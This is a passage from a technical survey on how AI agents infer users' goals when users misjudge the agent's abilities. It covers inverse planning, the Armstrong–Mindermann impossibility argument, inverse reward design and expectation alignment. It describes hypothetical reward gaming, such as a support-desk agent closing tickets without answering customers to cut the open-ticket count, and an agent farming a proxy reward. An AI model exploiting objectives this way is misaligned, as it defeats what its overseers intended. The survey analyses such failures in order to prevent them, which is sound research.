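*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that a user has a mental model of what the robot can do, as well as a model of the world. The robot represents its actions by their preconditions and effects, as Cohen and Perrault did with requests. A false belief about the robot's abilities could then be a wrong precondition or effect. For example, the user might think that the robot can pick up a cup only if the handle faces the robot. This would make the possible mistakes easier to list than if the agent had to consider every conceivable transition function.

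### The cost of so much planning

Belief-aware inverse planning requires a plan for each combination of goal and belief, so an agent considering ten possible goals and ten possible beliefs has to make a hundred plans to interpret one instruction. Users can also have goals and beliefs that no one has listed.

Language models can estimate what a person would do without planning it in full. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian formula for goals and beliefs but takes the probability of each action from a language model. The beliefs it covers are about where objects are. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) concerns a person and a robot who see the same construction from different sides. For each structure the person might be trying to build, a language model predicts what she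 would do, then compares the predictions with her actions so far. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to produce likely goals and beliefs, with their probabilities, without working through the formula.

Any of these could in principle include beliefs about the assistant. An agent might use a language model to estimate how likely someone is to request batches of five if she wants only the result but thinks longer runs lose rows. The estimate would be only as good as the model's representation of how mistaken people behave. A model that has learned to spot the most efficient way of doing something may underestimate the chance that a sensible person would ask for anything else.

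The agent also needs an accurate picture of its own abilities. Reddy and colleagues assume that the system knows how the machine really works, or can learn it separately. This was reasonable for a video game, but the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* all overestimated how many programming tasks they would solve. An agent that wrongly thinks it can transcribe forty tables in one run will mistake a user's accurate belief for an underestimate, and will attribute the stops she asked for to that supposed error even though she was right to ask for them. It should therefore also assign probabilities to the possible values of its own limit, and take her request as some evidence of it.

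## Why behaviour alone cannot separate false beliefs from unusual goals

In the forty-tables calculation, two very different users each had a 90% chance of asking for batches of five. One wanted only the result and thought that five was the limit. The other wanted to check the batches and knew that the agent could do all forty. Before the instruction, the mistaken user was four times as likely as the checker (0.40 against 0.10), and afterwards she was still four times as likely (0.64 against 0.16). Bayes' rule explains why the instruction made no difference:

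$$\frac{P(g_1,b_1 \mid u)}{P(g_2,b_2 \mid u)} = \frac{P(u \mid g_1,b_1)}{P(u \mid g_2,b_2)} \times \frac{P(g_1,b_1)}{P(g_2,b_2)}$$

When both combinations of goal and belief make the instruction $u$ equally likely, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. An observer can always turn an explanation based on an ordinary goal and a false belief into a rival that makes $u$ equally likely, by correcting the belief and supposing that the person values the prescribed steps for their own sake. Further instructions help only if they are more likely under one explanation than the other.

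In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. She prefers to see it go left because she thinks the grid it moves on wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. In fact, the left edge is a dead end. An agent that knows this, and assumes that she knows it too, wrongly concludes that she attaches a large reward to the left edge. Her false belief is about the grid, but a false belief about the robot's abilities could mislead the agent in the same way.

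### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a pair. Her reward function $R$ represents what she wants, and her planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and doing, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs, so a false capability belief is part of the planner. The argument then runs as follows:

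1. The observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and knows how the world works. More data would tell him nothing new.
2. A pair fits the evidence if $p(R)$ is that policy.
3. For every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. One planner that always works ignores its input and returns the observed policy.
4. Without assumptions about the planner, the evidence therefore rules out no goal at all.

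An agent that has to act without knowing the person's true goal could do great harm. Its *regret* is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that goal. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some possible goal for which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, in a language that can express basic operations briefly. Any pair that fits contains enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that minimum:

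- The person wants nothing, and follows the policy regardless.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and always picks the action she likes best at that moment.
- She wants never to do what she does, and always picks the action she likes least.

A reasonable account of the person also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra detail makes it longer than the absurd accounts, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong ones. Measures of complexity that include running time don't solve the problem either.

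They also show that reversing both the goal and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. A user who wants forty good tables and plans well behaves exactly like one who hates good tables and plans against her own wishes. The two descriptions are about equally complex, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

### Replies to the argument

The weakest step is the claim that a reasonable account must be more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it only informally. They point out that biases are intricate (arbitrary numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine), that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. These points suggest that a reasonable account is complex, but the claim requires it to be more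 complex than the shortest program for the policy. If people have goals and plan how to achieve them, the shortest program might work by representing those goals. The absurd accounts would then contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer.

The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one could be made against simplicity in physics, where simplicity seems to work well. A physicist could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the impossibility paper, replies that the two cases have different practical consequences. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one people use. Two accounts of a user's goals can also make the same predictions, but an agent that wants to help her would act differently depending on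 which it believed. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict what they will do and attributing preferences in order to satisfy them. The objection about complexity also does not address the reversed pair.

Another reply is that people understand one another's goals fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption, that people usually do what they expect to help, rules out absurd explanations, such as that the user hates good tables. But an agent interpreting instructions still has to work out whether a user who asks for batches is mistaken or wants to check them. The assumption doesn't settle this,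 because either user would be behaving sensibly given what they believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to illustrate a way forward. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her action is the same in both cases, but her goals are opposite. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, if they knew what the parts of that reasoning represented. Watching her play when she already knew Bob's cards would also help, though this again requires assumptions about how she plans.

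### Why perfect prediction would not be enough

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2015 in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even this observer needs a theory of the person's mistakes to work out what she wants. A perfectly accurate model of her behaviour lets a machine imitate her, errors included, but isn't enough to identify which parts of her behaviour the machine should discard to do better than she does. Christiano accepts that simple theories of error work in narrow areas such as driving, but doubts that they would work for running a company or designing a city.

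Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the theory of error from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around grids. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. A neural network stood in for the planner. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it pursued the goals they had inferred:

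| How the method treated the planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it first, from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The method in the last row was also the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do in new grids. It got 62 to 73% of their moves right, compared with 56 to 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. But its score for inferring goals was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the goals it inferred had little to do with what the demonstrators wanted.

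When the demonstrator was perfect, a network that had learned the planner from known rewards recovered less of the reward (86.9%) than an exact planning algorithm did (98.1%). The demonstrators were also simulated, with biases the researchers had chosen, so these percentages are weak evidence about real people.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues found a similar problem when estimating people's beliefs about a machine's controls. If they used only one task, the estimated internal model could predict that every action led to the best possible outcome. This model would explain anything a person did, because someone who thinks that every button will take her to the target has a good reason to press any of them. In the tables example, the equivalent would be a user who thinks that any instruction will produce forty perfect tables. Reddy and colleagues' method could in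 principle work without known rewards, but in practice not knowing them usually made the right internal model too hard to learn. They link the poor results of the competing method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### What each remedy assumes

An agent that sees a user work on several tasks with known goals can rule out the belief that every action succeeds, since the same button cannot lead to every target. Suppose a user asks an agent to rename 200 files, twenty at a time. A script will check all the names afterwards, so she has little reason to inspect the batches herself, and she probably doubts that the agent can manage 200 at once. To apply this to the tables, the agent has to assume that she has similar doubts about transcription. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, and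 users may well trust an agent with file names but not with scanned numbers.

**A prior that users' beliefs are close to the truth** rules out far-fetched misconceptions. This is a good assumption for experts, but it makes the agent more likely to mistake a real misconception for an unusual goal. In the tables calculation, an extreme version of this prior raised the probability that the user wanted to check from 0.32 to 0.82. The error would be most common with new users, who are probably mistaken most often.

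Direct questions provide more evidence, but an answer is itself behaviour, so the impossibility argument still applies. The agent has to assume that people answer sincerely and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. The wording also matters. Both the mistaken user and the checker would say yes to "Should I stop after every five?", but only the checker would say yes to "Would you still want the stops if I could do all forty accurately?"

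A record of what the user has seen the system do gives the agent evidence about the user's beliefs beyond the instruction itself. To use that evidence, the agent has to assume that the user noticed what happened and drew the obvious conclusion. Vafa and colleagues found that people who see a system answer one question often conclude nothing about how it will answer another, so a user who has seen an agent transcribe forty tables may still doubt that it can handle forty receipts.

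**Comparisons between examples** can separate goals from beliefs under conditions that Marklund and Van Roy state exactly. They suppose that a person shown part of a task being done scores it as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum is the reward for what she has seen, and $V(s_T)$ is what she expects to follow, rightly or wrongly. In the grid example, she values the left edge because she thinks the treasure is close by, so that value belongs in $V$. Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function represents her preferences between complete futures, and that she compares unfinished examples by imagining how each would continue, using a single model of the future in which the starting point has no lasting effect. Under these assumptions, they prove that if a reward function and some $V$ together explain her choices, that reward function ranks complete futures as she would.

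The agent could show her two runs that ended with the same forty accurate tables, one with stops and one without. She would already know how both runs turned out, so her choice would depend on whether she liked the stops.

This method assumes that she understands what happened in each example. If she doesn't, the agent also needs a model of what she thinks she saw, and Lang and Forré show that even an exact model may not be enough. For instance, if an evaluator always believes that a run was either both fast and accurate or neither, the agent can learn only the combined value of speed and accuracy from her ratings. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across examples to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

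False beliefs can also make goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so an observer cannot infer her preference from her action. An over-optimistic person risks falling in and heads for the reward she prefers. Similarly, the user who asked an agent to watch a ticket site overnight might never have mentioned that she wanted two seats for under £60 if she had known that the agent would stop when she closed the window.

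### Reading too much into an instruction

An agent that makes these assumptions may still have the wrong model of its user. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two such errors. A *literal* person simply pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* person also chooses actions that teach an observer what it is. (This sense of "literal" is unrelated to literal execution.) A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it expects.

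Suppose a robot is trying to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and sees someone use the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person who is happy with either would use the pavement half the time. A literal robot that started at even odds would therefore put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was, so a pedagogic robot would be certain that it was forbidden. That certainty would be unjustified if the person was not trying to teach anything.

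Milli and Dragan prove that misreading a literal person as pedagogic is never better than the opposite mistake. Write $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal person and robot, $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic ones, and $U$ for how well a pair does together. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot does as well as possible with the person it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.

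They also used data from 60 people who had crossed grids with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of them knew that a learner would watch and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's success. Even with this group, the literal robot inferred the rules at least as well as the pedagogic one, although the difference was not significant. One reason may be that only 70.0% of the people who were supposed to be teaching fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which explains only part of the result.

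The pedagogic model had predicted the teachers' behaviour better, so Milli and Dragan constructed a small example to show how a better predictor can be worse at inferring goals. One model makes the observed actions four times as likely as another does, but gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 where its own data give 2. With 3, the example would fail.)

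An AI agent should therefore be careful about treating every detail of an instruction as a deliberate signal. A user who copied "five at a time" from a colleague was not trying to teach the agent anything. But these results don't justify ignoring false beliefs, because both of Milli and Dragan's robots assume that people know what their actions do.

### Options the user never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

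A user who thinks an agent lacks an ability is in a similar position, because she never considers the options that depend on it. Suppose that she dislikes stops but thinks that five tables is the limit, so she chooses between one at a time and five at a time. These would mean 39 stops and 7 stops. Ten at a time would mean 3, and forty at once would mean none. For illustration, let each stop either cost her 0.1 or please her by 0.1, with even odds beforehand, and set $\beta$ in the noisy-rationality formula to 1. The agent's conclusion then depends on what it thinks she was choosing from:

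| Options the agent thinks she considered | Probability that she dislikes stops |
|---|---|
| One or five at a time (correct) | 0.96 |
| One, five, ten or forty | 0.85 |
| Five, ten or forty | 0.32 |

In the last row, the agent gets her preference backwards because she appears to have chosen the most stops, when she actually chose the fewest she thought possible. Adding forty to the list does limited harm as long as the agent also remembers that she could have asked for one at a time.

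Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. They measured regret against what the robot would have achieved if it had known the person's real options. When the best option was missing from the person's list but the robot's list included everything she had considered, average regret was 0.228. When the robot's list also left out some of her options, it was 2.059. Much of the higher average comes from a few very bad trials, since the median regret was zero and the worst was 24.7. Each average came from only 24 trials.

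An agent's mistakes about which options a user considered can also be harmless. If a user wants to check five tables at a time regardless of what the agent can do, she would have turned down forty at once. An agent that wrongly assumes she considered forty becomes more confident that she wants to check the tables, and it is right. In the simulations, adding options of this kind slightly improved the robot's results, with an average regret of −0.04. Leaving out inferior options that the person had considered gave an average regret of +0.04.

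Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and the robot is as likely to confuse the lists in one direction as in the other. Neither condition is safe to assume when a user underestimates an agent. If she only wants the finished tables, she would have chosen forty at once had she thought of it. An agent that knows its own abilities is also more likely to add options she never considered than to leave out ones she did. The proof therefore gives little reassurance in the cases where an agent most needs to recognise a needless step.

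An agent can sometimes detect that its model of the user is wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have a robot estimate $\beta$ along with the person's goal. If someone keeps pushing the robot's arm down because she wants cups carried close to the table, and none of the goals the robot knows about involve the table, her pushes look almost random. The estimate of $\beta$ falls, which is a sign that the robot doesn't understand her. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong goal can sometimes explain a person's input well. This is likely to happen when a user has a false belief about an agent's abilities. "She likes to check five at a time" fits the batch instruction perfectly, so an agent that had never considered that the user might be wrong about its abilities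 would get no sign of its mistake.

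## When the stated objective itself rests on a false model

Suppose the manager of a support desk prescribes no steps and tells an agent only to get the number of open tickets as low as possible. She believes the agent can close a ticket only by answering the customer, but it can also close tickets without replying, which is quicker. Her objective would have worked well if she had been right, but the agent can fully achieve it without answering anyone.

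She thought the act was impossible, so she didn't forbid it, as with other missing prohibitions. An objective makes the omission more dangerous because it can give the agent a reason to do the act.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study this kind of objective in *Expectation Alignment*. On their account, a person writing a reward function starts with certain outcomes in mind. She predicts what the agent would do to maximise a candidate function, and settles on one when the predicted behaviour produces those outcomes. Her prediction can be wrong because she misunderstands the agent or fails to work out what it would do.

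### What the person expects

The framework uses two models of the task. The human's model, $D^H$, contains the actions and transition function that the person believes the robot has, and the robot's true model, $D^R$, contains the real ones. (Mechergui and Sreedharan use "robot" for any AI agent.) Neither model includes a reward. For simplicity, both have the same states and starting point, so the person may be wrong about what the robot can do and what its actions lead to, but not about where it starts.

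The expectation set contains the outcomes she expects her objective to bring about or prevent. Each expectation limits how often the robot visits some group of states $S_e$:

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s)\;\; \mathcal{O}\;\; k$$

Here $x^{\pi}(s)$ is the *occupancy frequency*, which measures how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. $\mathcal{O}$ is a comparison such as $=$ or $>$, and $k$ is a number. The frequency must equal 0 for a state she expects the robot never to enter, and must be greater than 0 for a state she expects it to enter at some point.

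The other definitions build on these:

| Term | Meaning | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Human-sufficient reward | In the person's model, every policy she thinks the robot might choose meets all her expectations | She thinks that only answering customers closes tickets, so fewer open tickets would mean more answers |
| Misspecified reward | The reward is human-sufficient, but in the true model at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation | Closing tickets unanswered is optimal |
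| Expectation-aligned policy | The policy meets all her expectations in the true model | The agent answers customers and then closes their tickets |

An expectation-aligned policy may score worse on the stated objective than the policies it replaces. For example, a policy that answers customers leaves more tickets open than one that ignores them, because answering takes longer.

The manager could avoid the problem by stating her expectations directly, but Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons why people often don't. A reward function can be much shorter than a list of all the states the robot should visit or avoid. People also may not think it worth listing states they consider impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

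### Two switches

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press one of two switches. Switch A takes it to an unsafe state and switch B to a safe state, and it can do nothing after that. Its supervisor wants it to be safe but thinks switch A is the safe one.

A reward function in their framework assigns a number to each action in each state. The robot acts only once, so only $r_A$, the reward for pressing A, and $r_B$, the reward for pressing B, matter. The supervisor will accept a reward function only if it makes A the better choice, which requires $r_A > r_B$. The robot will reach safety only if $r_B > r_A$. No reward function can meet both conditions. The supervisor would reject any reward function that worked, because she would expect it to send the robot to the unsafe state.

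Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no reward function that is both human-sufficient and correct for the robot, but their proof depends on attaching rewards to the switches. If the supervisor could attach them to the end states, a reward of 1 for safety and 0 for danger would work under both her model and the robot's. She would expect the robot to press A, and it would press B instead, but it would still end up where she wanted.

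The theorem still holds if rewards can attach to end states, but it needs a different example. Suppose a supervisor wants a security robot that might turn up at either the east or the west door, so that burglars can't predict where it will be. She thinks that switch A sends it to a random door and switch B always sends it to the east door. In fact, A always sends it to the west door and B sends it to a random one. Let the rewards for arriving at the doors be $r_E$ and $r_W$. To be acceptable to her, a reward function must satisfy

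$$r_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_E + r_W) > r_B + r_E$$

and to be correct for the robot it must satisfy

$$r_B + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_E + r_W) > r_A + r_W$$

Adding the two gives $r_E + r_W > r_E + r_W$, which is impossible. But the robot can still meet her expectations in the true model by pressing B, which gives both doors the frequency above 0 that she wants.

Her wish for unpredictability is unusual, though. If a person only wants the robot to reach one place and avoid others, a reward for the goal and a large enough penalty for the forbidden places will work in both models, provided that each model allows some policy that does what she wants. Similarly, the support desk manager would accept a penalty for closing tickets unanswered, and it would be correct for the agent, but she has no reason to think of it. The theorem shows that an adequate reward function may not exist, but in everyday cases the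 more likely problem is that one exists and the user doesn't write it.

### Looking for one true reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already proposed that a robot should treat a stated reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the reward function literally, it may drive in.

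*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that would produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

The stated reward function has weights $\tilde{w}$ on features such as the amount of grass the robot crosses, and the true reward function has weights $w^*$. Alice has the environment $\tilde{M}$ in mind, and $\tilde{\phi}$ gives the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ would produce there. $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses well, as in the noisy-rationality formula.

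The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde{w}$. Because $\tilde{M}$ contains no lava, Alice's choice is equally likely whether she would hate lava or love it, so the robot remains uncertain about which is true. It then plans cautiously, choosing the route with the highest worst-case reward across the reward functions it considers plausible, and this route goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps with 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. The task was harder for both when they had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target before judging it, since they sometimes mistook lava for a target. But a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

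Alice's mistake is about terrain, but the same method could help at the support desk. Let $\tilde{M}$ be the desk as the manager imagines it, where the agent can close a ticket only by answering the customer. Closing a ticket unanswered is then like lava, a possibility missing from $\tilde{M}$. The manager's objective doesn't indicate whether she would mind, so a cautious agent wouldn't do it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that their theorem rules out methods like inverse reward design, because these look for one true reward function that applies in both the imagined and the real environment. This conclusion is too strong, because inverse reward design can score a robot's whole path, including where it ends up, and so can represent a supervisor who wants the robot to be safe whichever switch it presses. The method would still have trouble with the two switches, because a reward for pressing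 A fits both a supervisor who wants safety and one who wants the robot to press A. Acting cautiously would help little, since either switch might be the wrong one, so the robot would have to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the method, expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

### From the reward back to the expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm selects which questions to ask. It covers two simple kinds of expectation, about *goal states* that the robot should visit at some point and *forbidden states* that it should never enter.

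Looking for high and low rewards in the stated objective is not a reliable way to find them, because people often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, and they may say nothing about states they consider inevitable or impossible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly an agent can go wrong by treating such steps as goals. In their example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a valuable goal. It then has to wait a long time before it can try again.

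Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each wait lasts 100 steps on average. Going back and forth earns the person about 0.19 per step. If her reward function gives the intermediate state +1 because it leads to the goal, the agent maximizes the stated reward by staying there. It then collects 1 per step while the person loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Her belief that the intermediate state leads to the goal is true in this example, so the problem can arise even when she doesn't misunderstand the agent.

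The algorithm instead uses the rewards to work out what the person expected to happen:

1. In her model, it finds the states that no optimal policy for her reward function would visit. These are the possible forbidden states. If an optimal policy visited a state she wanted the robot to avoid, she would not have accepted the reward function.
2. It also finds the states that every optimal policy would visit. These are the possible goal states, since she would have rejected a reward function that allowed the robot to skip one of her goals.
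3. It searches the true model for a policy that visits all the possible goal states and avoids all the possible forbidden ones. If there is one, the robot follows it without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, the robot asks about the states that cause the conflict, with questions like "Do I need to avoid this?" It keeps the requirements the person confirms, drops those she rejects, and searches again.

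Suppose an office manager rewards a robot for reaching the archive quickly. She thinks it can't open the laboratory door, so she expects it to use the corridor. In fact it can open the door, and the corridor is closed for repairs. In her model, every optimal policy visits the corridor and the archive, and none visits the laboratory. The robot can't reach the archive without breaking one of these patterns, so it asks whether it has to use the corridor and whether it has to avoid the laboratory. If the corridor was only a way of getting to the archive and nobody minds a robot in the laboratory, it goes through the laboratory. If she tells it to stay out because an experiment is running there, which she had no reason to mention before, it reports that it can't do the task.

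The lists usually include many states that the person doesn't care about. If the algorithm models her correctly, these extra states can lead to unnecessary questions, but not to a broken expectation.

### An error in the printed constraints

To search for a policy in step 3, the algorithm solves a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the occupancy frequencies, and each state $s_i$ on either list has an extra variable $d_i \ge 0$ that measures how far the policy falls short of the requirement. The program makes the sum of these shortfalls as small as possible, subject to

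$$x(s_i) - d_i = 0 \;\text{ (possible forbidden states)}, \qquad x(s_j) + d_j \ge 0 \;\text{ (possible goal states)}$$

The robot asks about the states with positive shortfalls. The constraint on forbidden states works, because any visit to one makes its shortfall positive. But the constraint on goal states has no effect. Frequencies and shortfalls are never negative, so every policy satisfies it, even one where the robot never moves. The constraint on goal states the person has already confirmed has the same error. A robot using the printed program would never ask about a goal state, and might never visit one.

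This may be only a misprint, and it is easy to correct by replacing the zero with a small positive number $\varepsilon$:

$$x(s_j) + d_j \ge \varepsilon$$

The bound must be small because occupancy frequency gives less weight to later visits. If each step reduces a visit's weight by 10%, a single visit after 20 steps has a frequency of about 0.12. A bound of 0.2 would then rule out a good route.

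Even with the corrected program, the robot doesn't always ask the fewest questions. The program minimises the total shortfall rather than the number of states with a shortfall, so the robot might ask about three states it would pass through briefly when one question about a state it would visit often would have been enough.

### Tests on grids

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 squares. They had no human participants. The person's model was a slightly altered copy of the true one, and a program answered each question correctly. As a comparison, they used a modified version of inverse reward design that could not ask questions. The table gives the range of averages across grid sizes:

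| Grid | What the simulated person gets wrong | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway the robot can use | 2.2–14.3 | 1.6–3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 2.4–11.8 | 1.4–6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 1.4–4.4 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Puddle | Where the different kinds of terrain are | 2.4–5.0 | 0.9–1.3 |
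| Maze | Which paths are open | 1.7–7.5 | 1.0–1.5 |

The walkway grid comes closest to testing underestimation, because the person doesn't know about one way the robot can move. It also led to the most questions, an average of about 14 on a grid of 121 squares. The obstacle, puddle and maze grids test false beliefs about the map. The algorithm took less than four minutes on average even on the largest grids. Minimax-regret querying, an existing method that also asks questions, solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit.

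The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the step that infers a range of possible reward functions, which is what makes the original method cautious. Their version gave a high reward to every possible goal state and a negative reward to every possible forbidden one. Many of the possible goal states were probably squares on the way to the goal, so the robot may have lingered on them, like the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example. The broken expectations show that the simulated people's mistakes mattered, but they don't show how well full inverse reward design would have handled them.

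The original work's table also gives no count of broken expectations for the new algorithm. Mechergui and Sreedharan rely on a guarantee that there will be none, and for goal states that guarantee holds only with the corrected constraint.

### When the person also supplies a plan

An objective is easier to interpret if the person also explains how she expects the agent to achieve it. An earlier paper, *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up to the cupboard, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so she has clearly overestimated its abilities. If it ignored her plan and made tea as efficiently as possible, it would use the stale leaves within reach.

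The robot runs the plan in the user's model. In the result, she has tea made with good leaves, and the robot has used a ladder. Assuming her plan would have given her everything she wanted, her goal must be some part of this result. The robot can then ask about the parts it can't achieve together, such as whether it has to use the ladder, and find another way to get the good leaves.

The wording of the robot's questions matters because the user won't think to mention things she takes for granted. Asking "Are you sure you only want tea?" is therefore unlikely to help. She would never specify that the tea should contain water, but she could answer at once if the robot asked whether she would mind tea without it.

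The tests in *Goal Alignment* cover overestimation. To create the simulated person's model of the robot, the researchers deleted some of the requirements and effects of the robot's actions, so the person thought the robot could do things in situations where it couldn't. In 13 of 25 problems, the robot didn't need to ask anything because it could bring about everything the person's plan would have achieved. In the other 12, it asked between 2.6 and 29.3 questions on average.

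In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models could reason in this way. They gave each model a person's plan, an accurate description of the task and the person's mistaken version, then asked it to list all the person's goals, including unstated ones. Both descriptions gave the robot the same actions, so the person's false beliefs were about the starting situation. None of the models asked a question before answering, but the prompt had requested an answer, so this is weak evidence that they would fail to ask in ordinary use.

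In a second experiment, the models first asked questions, which another language model answered in place of the person. The replies helped some models on some tasks and made others worse. Gemma-4-26B's share of completely correct lists rose from 13% to 42% on a block-stacking task, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 52% to 37% on a task about planetary rovers. Qwen also added goals that the person didn't have more often, in 36% of its answers on average, up from 11%.

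The model playing the person sometimes gave false answers and sometimes just listed the goals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a good question. The models tested were also fairly small. The results do show that asking isn't enough, because an agent also has to use the answers well.

Sikes and Sreedharan also describe how changing the robot's surroundings can make its normal behaviour match what people expect, without any need for questions. In the office example, someone could lock the laboratory door so that the robot can't open it.

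### Knowing the person's model

Both of Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithms start with a complete and correct description of what the person believes. The two researchers suggest that a robot could first learn these beliefs from her behaviour, as in Reddy and colleagues' work on machine controls, but they don't test the combination.

A mistake in this description can cause harm without warning. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the office manager knows that it can open the laboratory door. In the model it attributes to her, the quickest route goes through the laboratory, so the robot never lists the laboratory as a possible forbidden state. It goes in without asking and may ruin the experiment.

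Tulli and colleagues reduce this risk by considering a set of models that the person might have, as in their example of the tourist and the art museum. They also tested how 54 participants reacted to the questions. In one of two scenarios, participants asked an office robot for coffee. They believed it couldn't open the fridge or pantry, where the light roast was, so they expected it to use dark roast from the shelf. One robot asked about every possible location or action, and another asked a single question selected by the researchers' method. Across both scenarios, 68.5% of participants preferred the robot that asked one question.

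The participants' answers raise a concern about methods that rely on correct replies. Only 68.1% matched what the researchers considered the best way to do the task, and almost everyone gave a different answer about loading the coffee beans. Tulli and colleagues take this as evidence that people have expectations they don't state. Some participants may also have misunderstood the questions. If so, an agent that treated every answer as a firm requirement would sometimes rule out a plan the person would have liked.

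### Beliefs about how well the robot plans

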